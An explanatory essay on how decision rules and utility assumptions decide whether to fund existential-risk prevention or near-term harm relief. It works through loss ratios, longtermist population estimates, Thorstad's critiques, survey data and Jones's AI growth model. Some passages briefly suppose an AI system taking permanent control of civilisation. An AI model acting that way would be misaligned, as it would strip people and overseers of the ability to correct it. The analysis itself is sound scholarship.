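# Comparing existential risk with near-term harms: how the answer depends on utilities and on the decision rule

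## What is being compared, and what do the utility numbers mean?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A near-term harm is damage that is happening now or expected soon, and from which society as a whole can recover. Governments, foundations and private donors fund work against both, but their budgets are limited, so they can't spend the same money on both. Many people who think about how to divide the money multiply the probability that each programme will make a difference by the value of that difference, and favour the programme with the larger product.

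Expected value calculations often favour work on existential risk. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the usual reason, which is that the possible losses are so large that even a tiny cut in their probability could plausibly have a very high expected value. Whether that settles the matter depends on how much worse the catastrophe is than the ordinary harm, and on the decision rule, which is the procedure for ranking the available acts. The best-known rule multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, but there are other rules, and some of them don't use probabilities.

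### Which harms are existential

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The review *Extinction of the human species* uses nearly the same wording and treats existential risk as closely related to, but distinct from, extinction risk.

Greaves explains why extinction alone is a poor definition of existential catastrophe. Humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the worry must be about *premature* extinction. From an impartial point of view, it also would not be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* gave way to equally intelligent and sentient successors. And this definition leaves out outcomes that analysts fear about as much, such as a nuclear war that reduces the survivors to subsistence,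 with advanced civilisation never returning, or a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to take permanent control of the world. Greaves therefore considers a wider definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She leaves "large" vague, suggesting 90 per cent but adding that 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

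Bostrom's nearest category for non-existential harms is the "endurable" global risk. His examples are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. He adds that endurable does not mean acceptable, and that such an event can be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. Most near-term harms are smaller than this and many are local, but they share the important feature that society as a whole can recover.

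Permanence separates existential catastrophes from near-term harms, and timing matters little. A catastrophe that wiped out humanity next year would still be existential. But permanence can be hard to recognise at the time. Greaves points out that people living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain the regime would last, so on some definitions they could not yet know whether an existential catastrophe had happened.

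Programmes are harder to classify than outcomes. Greaves lists a global pandemic as a possible existential catastrophe but treats COVID-19 as an ordinary one. Faster vaccine development would help against both, so a budget that counts it under only one heading will understate its benefits.

### One choice in three possible states

Decision theorists describe a choice by its acts, states and outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the statistician Leonard Savage's scheme, in which a state is a feature of the world that the chooser does not control and is unsure about. An outcome is a good or bad result that matters to her, and an act assigns an outcome to each state.

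Suppose a planner can fund one of two programmes. Act N reduces a near-term harm, and act X is meant to prevent an existential catastrophe. In state A, the catastrophe happens unless the planner chooses X. In state B, there is no threat. In state C, the catastrophe happens whatever she does.

| | State A: catastrophe unless X | State B: no threat | State C: catastrophe regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
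| Probability | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.01 |
| Utility of act N | 1 − L | 1 | 1 − L |
| Utility of act X | 0 | 0 | −L |

A utility of 0 represents a world in which the near-term harm continues and no catastrophe occurs. Averting the harm adds 1, and the catastrophe subtracts L. L, the *loss ratio*, is the utility destroyed by the catastrophe divided by the utility gained by averting the near-term harm. The *pivotal probability*, p, is the probability of state A, in which the catastrophe will happen unless the planner chooses X. The figures 0.001 and 0.01 are illustrative, not estimates of a real risk.

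The pivotal probability, p, is easy to confuse with the total risk. If the planner chooses N, the chance of catastrophe is 0.011, because catastrophe occurs in both A and C. If she chooses X, the chance is 0.010, so p is the difference, 0.001. She could not work out p from a published estimate that some risk stands at 1.1 per cent unless she also knew how much of that risk her own programme could remove.

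The table is simplified in two ways. It counts the near-term gain in full even where the catastrophe follows, which is fair if the relief arrives first. It also has no state in which X causes the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

Chu and Halpern's *Great Expectations. Part II* defines a "decision situation" as the acts, states and consequences, which are the objective part of the problem. A "decision problem" adds the tastes and beliefs of the person choosing. A decision rule takes the whole decision problem and returns a ranking of the acts. Two planners could agree on every row and column heading in the table and still disagree about L or p. Even if they agreed on all the numbers, they could choose differently by applying different rules.

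### From an order to a scale

The planner needs to know how much worse extinction is, not just that it is worse, because the four possible outcomes rank in the same order whether L is 2 or a million. For any L above 1, the order from best to worst is harm averted and no catastrophe (1), harm but no catastrophe (0), harm averted and then catastrophe (1 − L), and both together (−L).

A utility function that records only the order of outcomes is *ordinal*, and expected utilities calculated from it mean nothing. The Stanford entry shows this with two even gambles, one between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, the other between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if only the order matters, 10 can replace 5. The second average then becomes 5 and the ranking of the gambles flips, although nobody's preferences among the outcomes have changed.

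To fix the distances between outcomes as well as their order, the planner needs a *cardinal* scale. The standard way to construct one goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. It measures how much someone prefers one thing to another by the risks she would run to get it. Applied to the table, the method offers the planner a choice. She can have, for certain, the world in which the near-term harm continues and no catastrophe comes. Or she can have the harm averted, at the price of a probability q that a catastrophe follows. Now raise q until she is indifferent. At that point the two options have equal expected utility:

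0 = (1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − L) = 1 − qL, and so L = 1/q.

A planner who would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to avert the harm has a loss ratio of a million. If she would accept at most a one-in-a-billion chance, her loss ratio is a billion.

The method works only if her preferences hang together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly which conditions, or axioms, they have to meet:

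- *Completeness*: for any two options, she prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence*: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does when each comes as part of a lottery with the same chance of some third thing, C.

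The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a condition called *reduction*, which the Stanford entry treats as a technical assumption. Under reduction, only the final probabilities of the prizes matter, however many stages the lottery has. The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy these conditions if and only if she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility on some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and its unit.

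All of the axioms can be disputed, and the doubts matter for this comparison. The Stanford entry questions completeness by asking whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Ranking a disease programme against the survival of humanity is hardly easier. Continuity rules out a planner who would accept *no* chance of extinction, however small, in exchange for relief from an ordinary harm. For her there is no q, and so no finite L. Many people similarly feel that they would accept no chance of their own death for $10. Yet, as the same entry points out, they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

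The economist Maurice Allais's paradox is a well-known counterexample to independence. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 of $2,400 and one of nothing. But if those 66 chances pay nothing instead of $2,400 in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. Under independence, this change should make no difference because it is the same in both options.

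### "A million times worse"

If the axioms hold, the planner has a utility function, but its zero and unit are conventions, like those of a temperature scale. Ratios between temperatures depend on the scale used. 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10 degrees Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. Comparisons between intervals do not depend on the choice between these scales. The steps from 0 to 10 and from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius are equal, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

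Someone who claims that extinction is a million times worse than some ordinary harm might assign a utility of 0 to the present state of the world, −1 to the world with the harm, and −1,000,000 to extinction. Adding 10 to every utility changes none of her preferences, but the values become 10, 9 and −999,990. The utility of extinction divided by the utility of the world with the harm is now −111,110, which is meaningless. However, the drops from the present world to extinction and to the world with the harm are still 1,000,000 and 1, so their ratio is still a million. Multiplying every utility by a positive number also preserves this ratio.

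So the claim makes sense as a ratio of differences, which is what L is. A ratio of levels would need an argument for a privileged zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out. Greaves also uses a difference in value. She identifies the value of humanity's future with what would be lost if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly, so she can speak of losing half of it without saying where zero lies.

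The theorem also provides no way to compare units of utility between people, since each person has her own scale. Two people may rank every lottery the same way even if one finds the outcomes wonderful or terrible and the other finds them all middling. L therefore belongs to whoever is choosing, or to an explicit moral theory about how to add up many people's interests. One cannot calculate it by averaging a population's private utilities without a further argument about how to compare them.

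Economists have also disagreed about whether these numbers measure value. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Savage warned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's function with an older notion of utility that had nothing to do with risk. Kenneth Arrow went further and called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Quiggin contrasts these views with Peter Wakker's remark that game theorists already use the same function outside lotteries, as a unit of exchange between players, and that this use is as open to dispute as its use in judging welfare.

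The dispute matters because a planner could report a large L for two different reasons. She may think that extinction would destroy an enormous amount of value, or she may value the future more modestly but hate to gamble with it. We can't tell which from her answers to questions about lotteries, because either attitude lowers the q she will accept. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes Lara Buchak's rival theory, which distinguishes the two by representing attitudes to risk separately in the formula.

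### When prevention has the higher expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. From the table,

EU(N) = p(1 − L) + P(B) + P(C)(1 − L) = 1 − pL − P(C)L

EU(X) = −P(C)L

EU(X) − EU(N) = pL − 1

X has the higher expected utility when L is greater than 1/p, the *break-even loss ratio*. When p is 0.001, this ratio is 1,000. If L is 500, N has an expected utility of −4.5 and X has −5, so the planner should fund the near-term work. If L is 2,000, N has −21 and X has −20, so she should fund prevention.

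P(C) does not affect the comparison, because in state C the planner loses L whichever act she picks and N still brings its gain of 1. If P(C) rises from 0.01 to 0.1 at the expense of state B, the scores for L = 2,000 fall to −201 and −200, but the gap between them stays the same. Two planners who agree on p and L should therefore make the same choice, even if one thinks humanity is probably doomed and the other thinks it is probably safe. A planner who used the total risk of 0.011 in place of p would put the break-even ratio at about 91 and would switch to prevention at far too low a value of L.

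The result depends on the near-term gain counting in every state. If the relief would come too late to matter in worlds where the catastrophe happens, N is worth −L in A and C, and the break-even ratio becomes P(B)/p. With the base probabilities that is 989, hardly a change. But P(C) now matters, and at P(C) = 0.5 the ratio falls to 499, since half the time the near-term work would achieve nothing lasting. The possibility that X backfires raises the break-even ratio. If X has a probability d of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, the planner has to replace p with p − d. With d at 0.0004, L must exceed about 1,667 for prevention to come out ahead.

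Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed lotteries with known odds. Nobody knows the odds of the end of humanity, so here p has to be a degree of belief. Savage's theorem covers that case. If a person's preferences over acts satisfy his longer list of axioms, one can derive both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities from those preferences. The calculation is then legitimate for that person. But the theorem doesn't make 0.001 a better guess than 0.0001, and the smaller figure would raise the break-even ratio from 1,000 to 10,000.

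The lottery set L at 1/q, where q is the largest chance of catastrophe that the planner would accept for the near-term gain, so pL > 1 exactly when p > q. Choosing N over X means accepting an extra chance p of catastrophe for that same gain. If the planner fixed L by considering this gamble, she had already decided between N and X before calculating pL.

She learns something new from the calculation only if L comes from somewhere else. She might build it from easier comparisons. Suppose she would accept one chance in 1,000 of a regional disaster to avert the ordinary harm, and one chance in 1,000 of extinction to avert the regional disaster. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, her L is a million, even if she had never compared the harm with extinction directly. Or she might take L from an ethical theory, for instance by counting the lives at stake. Then she also needs a reason to rank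 acts by the expectation of that quantity. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists the missing step as a separate premise in the argument for expected utility, namely that the function the theorem delivers is the agent's true utility function.

The break-even ratio also changes if a programme reduces both kinds of harm. If X also delivers a fifth of the near-term gain, it has to make up only the remaining four fifths, and the ratio falls from 1,000 to 800. If N would prevent the catastrophe in a quarter of the cases that make up state A, the ratio rises to about 1,333. A single programme that did both jobs in full would be at least as good as N in every state and better than X in every state, so the planner could choose it without assigning a utility to extinction.

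## Where do the values for extinction, irreversible loss and ordinary harm come from?

Economists and health researchers have methods for putting numbers on death and illness, which could give the planner a value for L that doesn't depend on her choice between N and X. But they designed these methods for small risks to individuals, and each method has problems when everyone dies at once.

### Methods built for small risks

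The *standard gamble* in health research is the same lottery that fixed L at 1/q, but with the respondent's own death in place of the catastrophe. She chooses between living in ill health for certain and taking a treatment that will either restore her to full health or kill her. If she would accept up to a 5 per cent risk of death to escape chronic pain, life with the pain scores 0.95 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

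To value extinction this way, an interviewer would have to ask about everyone's death instead of the respondent's. Most people can think about a 5 per cent risk, but few could say whether they would accept a risk of one in a million and refuse one of one in 100,000. Yet those two risks imply values of L that differ tenfold.

The *value of a statistical life* comes from what people pay for safety or the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is an exchange rate between money and small risks. A payment of $100 barely changes a person's budget, but someone facing certain death can offer no more than she owns, which for nearly everyone is far less than $10 million. Multiplying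 $10 million by 8 billion people gives $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay it.

Wages for risky jobs also don't measure how workers would value dying along with everyone else. A worker who accepts a riskier job assumes that the world will carry on if she dies, with her children provided for and her colleagues finishing her work. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, mentions several losses that philosophers associate with extinction and that no individual death involves, such as the end of every culture and family, and of all art and science.

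*Disability-adjusted life years* measure illness and death on one scale. They add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness, weighted by its severity from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). A programme that saves 10,000 young children who would each live another 60 years averts the loss of 600,000 disability-adjusted life years. If the average person alive today has 40 years left, extinction would cause a loss of 320 billion, so L is about 533,000. The method is useful for comparing a disabling disease with a fatal one, but it counts only the lifetimes of people who already exist.

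### Ten thousand lives against 8 billion

It is simpler to count lives. Suppose act N saves 10,000 people and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Then

L = 8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 800,000,

and the break-even pivotal probability is 1/L, or 1.25 in a million.

Under this count, extinction is 800,000 times as bad as the ordinary harm. It gives every death the same weight, including the last ones, and considers only the lives of people alive now. The money value of a life would not change the ratio, because it cancels out.

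But most of the people whom extinction would deprive of a life have not been born. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives three estimates of the expected number of future people. The "restricted" estimate is 10¹⁴, or 10 billion lives per century over the million years or so that a mammalian species might last. The "low" estimate is 10¹⁸ and the main estimate is 10²⁴. These larger figures allow for the possibility that humanity settles other planets or that conscious digital beings exist.

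These numbers are averages over possible futures, so they depend mostly on the futures with the most people. A 0.01 per cent chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds at least 10³² lives to the expected number, while a 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore regard even 10²⁴ as conservative. They also test their argument on the smaller figures so that it doesn't depend entirely on slim chances of vast populations.

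They then ask how many lives $100 would save. Insecticide-treated bednets, their benchmark for near-term work, save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Against this they set three ways of reducing existential risk:

| Expected lives per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
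| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The pandemic row assumes a 1-in-22,000 chance of an extinction-level pandemic over the next century, and that spending $250 billion would cut that chance by 1 per cent. The AI row assumes at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe over the same period, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would cut that chance by 1 per cent.

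On the smallest estimate of the future, bednets save more lives per $100 than either the asteroid or the pandemic programme. Only AI work saves more than bednets, and its evidence is the weakest. Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it and that they chose the inputs by judgement. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001 per cent and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of that chance, $100 would save 0.001 lives, well below the figure for bednets. They call this combination unreasonable but accept that the point is contentious.

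### How long would humanity last if it survived this century?

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that large totals like these ignore the dangers that later generations will face. He criticises, for example, a calculation by Bostrom, who supposed that Earth could support 10¹⁶ lives over the next billion years and inferred that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. But humanity would have to survive 10 million centuries for all those lives to be lived. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, it could face a risk of no more than about two in a million in each century. Many people who work on existential risk put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent.

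If the risk is r in every century, the expected number of centuries after this one is (1 − r)/r, which is 4 when r is 20 per cent and 99 when r is 1 per cent. The restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives falls to 40 billion in the first case and about a trillion in the second.

High risk also affects p, and Thorstad's model in *High risk, low reward* shows how the two effects combine. Let v be the value of a century of human life and g the value of the near-term programme. Preventing a catastrophe this century secures the present century and, on average, another (1 − r)/r centuries. Together they are worth v/r, so L = v/(rg). If the prevention programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk, then p = fr, and

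pL = fr × v/(rg) = fv/g.

The r cancels because a planner who thinks the risk is 20 per cent has a larger p than one who thinks it is 2 per cent, but an L that is smaller by the same factor. Removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth only one century of human life. That is still a great deal, but a programme that removed a trillionth of the risk would be worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty might well be worth more.

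The cancellation depends on risk staying constant. If it is r₁ this century and r₂ in every later century, the result becomes

pL = (fv/g) × (r₁/r₂).

So the planner needs to know how dangerous this century is compared with later ones. Some writers believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will become very low. With r₁ at 20 per cent and r₂ at 0.01 per cent, the same programme is worth 2,000 times as much as it is under constant risk. Humanity could then expect 10,000 more centuries, which at 10 billion lives per century gives Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives. If the danger lasts for five centuries instead of one, the chance of surviving the other four is about 41 per cent, so the gain falls by a little more than half. Thorstad thinks the time-of-perils hypothesis is poorly supported. Most of his disagreement with people who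 assign very large values to L is about this forecast.

He also considers futures in which each century is worth more than the last. If value grows by the same amount each century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5 times the value of the present century when risk is constant at 20 per cent per century, and 50 times when it is constant at 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5 and almost 50,000. Growth therefore raises L most for people who are optimistic about survival.

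The correction can reverse a comparison between biosecurity and global health. Greaves and MacAskill use pandemic figures from a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. In one of the study's models, biosecurity spending saves a year of life for $18 to $50, which is less than Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for the best global health programmes. Thorstad recalculates the cost with a total risk of 20 per cent per century, and assumes that the programme lowers the risk only in this century. The cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1 per cent, it is $1,800 to $5,000.

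A planner who is unsure about later risk should average the length of the future over the possible values of r₂ rather than insert her best guess, because the optimistic possibilities heavily affect that average. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, contrasts an annual extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, associated with the economist Nicholas Stern, with Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent implies 1,000 more years on average, and 0.01 per cent implies 10,000. Someone who finds both equally credible should expect 5,500 years. This corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018 per cent, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. But if she is unsure about this century's risk for the same reasons, her p is also smaller in the optimistic cases, and some of the advantage disappears.

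Population may also be smaller than these estimates assume. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, below the level that replaces each generation. On that path, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if no catastrophe happens. This is a reasonable extrapolation from present trends, but L is an average over all the paths that population might take. Giving a 1 per cent chance to the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ would add a trillion expected lives, more than thirty times the number of births in the projection.

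### Whether future people count as much

Planners who agree on how many people will live in the future may still disagree about how much weight to give them. *Pure time preference* means valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, a life 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a life today. If 100 million people are born every year for ever, their discounted total is 100 million ÷ 0.01, or 10 billion lives, not much more than the present population. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. They say that moral philosophers almost unanimously favour a rate of zero. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of specialists 38 per cent agreed with a zero rate.

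Extinction risk enters the sum in the same way as a discount rate, but for a different reason. A planner who multiplies future welfare by the chance of survival does so because future people might not exist, whereas one who applies pure time preference gives them less weight even if she is certain they will exist.

A deeper disagreement is over whether it is a loss if someone is never born. On the *total view* in population ethics, the best outcome is the one with the most welfare overall, so the absence of billions of happy people makes the world much worse. On *person-affecting views*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. These views set aside all 10²⁴ future lives but still count 8 billion present deaths, so L returns to 800,000. But if humanity died out because people gradually stopped having children, nobody would die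 early, and L could be close to zero apart from the hardship of the last generations.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that their case for preventing extinction depends on population ethics, but they don't think their case for AI safety does. In some of the scenarios that worry them, an AI system or a dictator who controls one takes permanent charge of a large, long-lasting civilisation. Future people exist either way, and the planner affects how well they live. On some person-affecting views, populations made up of different individuals can't be compared even then, but Greaves and MacAskill reject those views as implausible.

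The total view also needs the assumption that future lives will be good on average. If most of them would be miserable, extinction would prevent more harm than it caused, and L would be negative.

The table below compares these assumptions. The near-term programme saves 10,000 lives in every row, and the losses include the 8 billion people alive today.

| Which lives count | Lives lost | L | Break-even p |
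|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 8 billion | 800,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Future people discounted at 1% a year | 18 billion | 1.8 million | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Declining population, 30 billion still to be born | 38 billion | 3.8 million | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 billion per century, 20% risk in each | 48 billion | 4.8 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 billion per century, 1% risk in each | about 10¹² | about 10⁸ | about 10⁻⁸ |
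| Greaves and MacAskill, restricted estimate | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, low estimate | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, main estimate | 10²⁴ | 10²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |

The values in the first four rows differ by at most a factor of six, although they come from quite different views about ethics and demography. The value in the last row is more than 20 trillion times larger than the fourth. A planner whose programme has a p of one in 100,000 would fund prevention using the value in any row, while one whose p is one in a trillion would fund it only using the values in the last two.

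### Parfit's comparison and what surveys add

Perhaps L could come from the public instead. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because humanity could recover from the first but would lose its whole future in the second.

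In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction. They changed the wording to "no catastrophe", a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills 100 per cent. They chose 80 per cent so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then judged whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or between 80 and 100 per cent. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

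They recruited 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students, as well as 71 people who named existential risk reduction as their most important cause. They randomly assigned each participant to one version of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, they reminded participants to think about the long-term consequences. In a fourth, they told participants that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future better than today "in every conceivable way".

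| Share finding extinction uniquely bad | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

With the plain wording, most people answered as Parfit predicted. But in both countries, a short reminder about the future doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so many of the original answers probably reflect what people happened to think about rather than a settled rejection of future value. The effect of sterilisation was weaker in the American sample, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. In the last version, people were told to assume both full recovery and a superb future, so it tests what people would think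 if they believed in such a future. The results also exclude anyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including about a third of the Oxford students who saw the plain wording.

The answers put a loose limit on L. Let D be the loss from the catastrophe that kills 80 per cent and E the loss from extinction. Someone who finds extinction uniquely bad thinks that E − D is greater than D, and therefore that E is more than twice D. If D is 6.4 billion deaths, the majority who disagree think extinction is no worse than 12.8 billion deaths, and their L for a programme that saves 10,000 people is at most 1.28 million. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, E is more than 15,000 times D. The question doesn't show whether participants who gave Parfit's answer had that ratio in mind or a ratio of three.

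Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, followed this up with new surveys but didn't repeat Parfit's comparison. About two thirds of their American and Chinese respondents said extinction within a century would be bad, and about a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad. The median American put its probability this century at 5 per cent but said it would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing it became society's highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent.

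Those thresholds refer to the total risk, not to p, so they don't show that L is small. The answers also vary with the question. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, and the median respondent wanted to spend 11 per cent of the world's income on it. When another American sample ranked it against seven ordinary issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

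Two experiments suggest that respondents don't derive their priorities from probabilities and values. Coleman and colleagues asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then asked the same about extinction. Being asked about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but those participants gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than the others did. Spending 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to calculate expected values didn't change their priorities either. A planner can use these surveys to learn what the public wants, but not to derive a consistent L.

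### Permanent losses short of extinction

So far L has stood for the loss of everything that would have come after the catastrophe. If a permanent totalitarian regime destroys only a share s of the future's value, the loss is roughly sL, ignoring any immediate deaths. For a regime that destroys 70 per cent of the value, the break-even probability is 1/(0.7L), only about 1.4 times that for extinction.

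Bostrom's rule for choosing between interventions, *Maxipok*, tells anyone acting for the impartial good to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule does not distinguish degrees of loss. It is convenient because the planner needs only probabilities and doesn't have to decide how good each surviving future would be.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this leaves out too much. In its example, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently lowering the value of the future by 5 per cent. If surviving without this government has a value of 1, refusing it has an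 expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has a value of 0.95, but Maxipok recommends accepting it.

The essay splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. An action that changes P_b to P_x and K_b to K_x has a total effect of

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

In the example, the change in survival contributes 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the change in quality contributes 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. Under maxipok, only the 0.01 counts.

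Ignoring quality would do little harm if nearly all possible futures were either extremely good or almost worthless, and the planner could not produce one in between. The essay calls this condition *Dichotomy*. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk becomes less useful if likely futures vary continuously in value. He defended the concept by suggesting that all sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. The essay's objection is that a dictator with permanent power might learn what is right and not care, or might take steps never to find out.

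Another defence is that the best uses of resources are so much better than ordinary ones that any future without them is close to worthless by comparison. According to the essay, the evidence for this is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the next most intense. But most people would not swap ten years as good as their best moments for a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience. A further defence is that value has an upper limit, which raises questions about bounded utility functions that go beyond the choice between these two kinds of future.

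The more persuasive objection is that different groups might divide the future's resources. If one group uses its share very well and the others waste theirs, the future could have any value from almost nothing to the maximum, depending on the size of the first group's share. Dichotomy then fails even if the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than the rest.

Maxipok could still be a good rule if every change except existential catastrophe eventually faded. The essay argues, however, that people may make irreversible decisions this century. Advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, or groups could settle different star systems and defend them permanently. The essay claims that such lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century. It explains how lock-in could happen but does not calculate its probability, so the world-government case is stronger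 as a counterexample to Maxipok than as evidence about where to spend money.

Small permanent changes can also alter the near-term side of the ratio. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately leave out the long-run effects of bednets, though they doubt bednets are the best way to improve the far future. Thorstad cites economists who think wars and famines in the coming decades could change the number of future lives by perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. If saving 10,000 people today also raised the value of a future of 10¹⁴ lives by one part in a billion, the programme's benefit would grow by the equivalent of 100,000 lives, and L would fall from 10 billion to about 900 million.

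## How much does the answer change when only the utilities change?

Two planners can both maximise expected utility and agree on every probability, yet make opposite choices because they disagree about how much people gain from becoming richer. In the best-known worked example, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk from artificial intelligence a society should accept in return for much faster economic growth. He later published the working paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024) in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

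In the decision table, using the AI is act N, because it relieves poverty and perhaps disease, and refraining is act X. The highest extinction risk a planner would accept for those gains is q from the earlier lottery, so her loss ratio L is again 1/q.

### How quickly extra consumption loses value

Jones gives everyone the utility function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1,

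where c is yearly consumption and ū is a constant. Economists call this *constant relative risk aversion*, because a person's attitude to gambling with a given percentage of her consumption doesn't depend on how rich she is. The parameter γ sets the curvature. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. Someone with log utility (γ = 1) is indifferent to a gamble with an even chance of doubling or halving her consumption. With γ = 2 she would give up 20 per cent of her consumption to avoid that gamble, and with γ = 3 about 31 per cent.

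If γ is greater than 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. Utility therefore approaches ū but never reaches it. Log utility has no such ceiling, although it rises very slowly.

Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero by convention, so ū must be large enough for life to be better than death. He calculates ū from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, a year of life is worth $250,000, or about six times the average American's consumption of $40,000. If today's consumption is 1, a year of life today has a utility of 6 for every value of γ. The ceiling on utility is then 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3, so unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth or a twelfth better than it is now, respectively.

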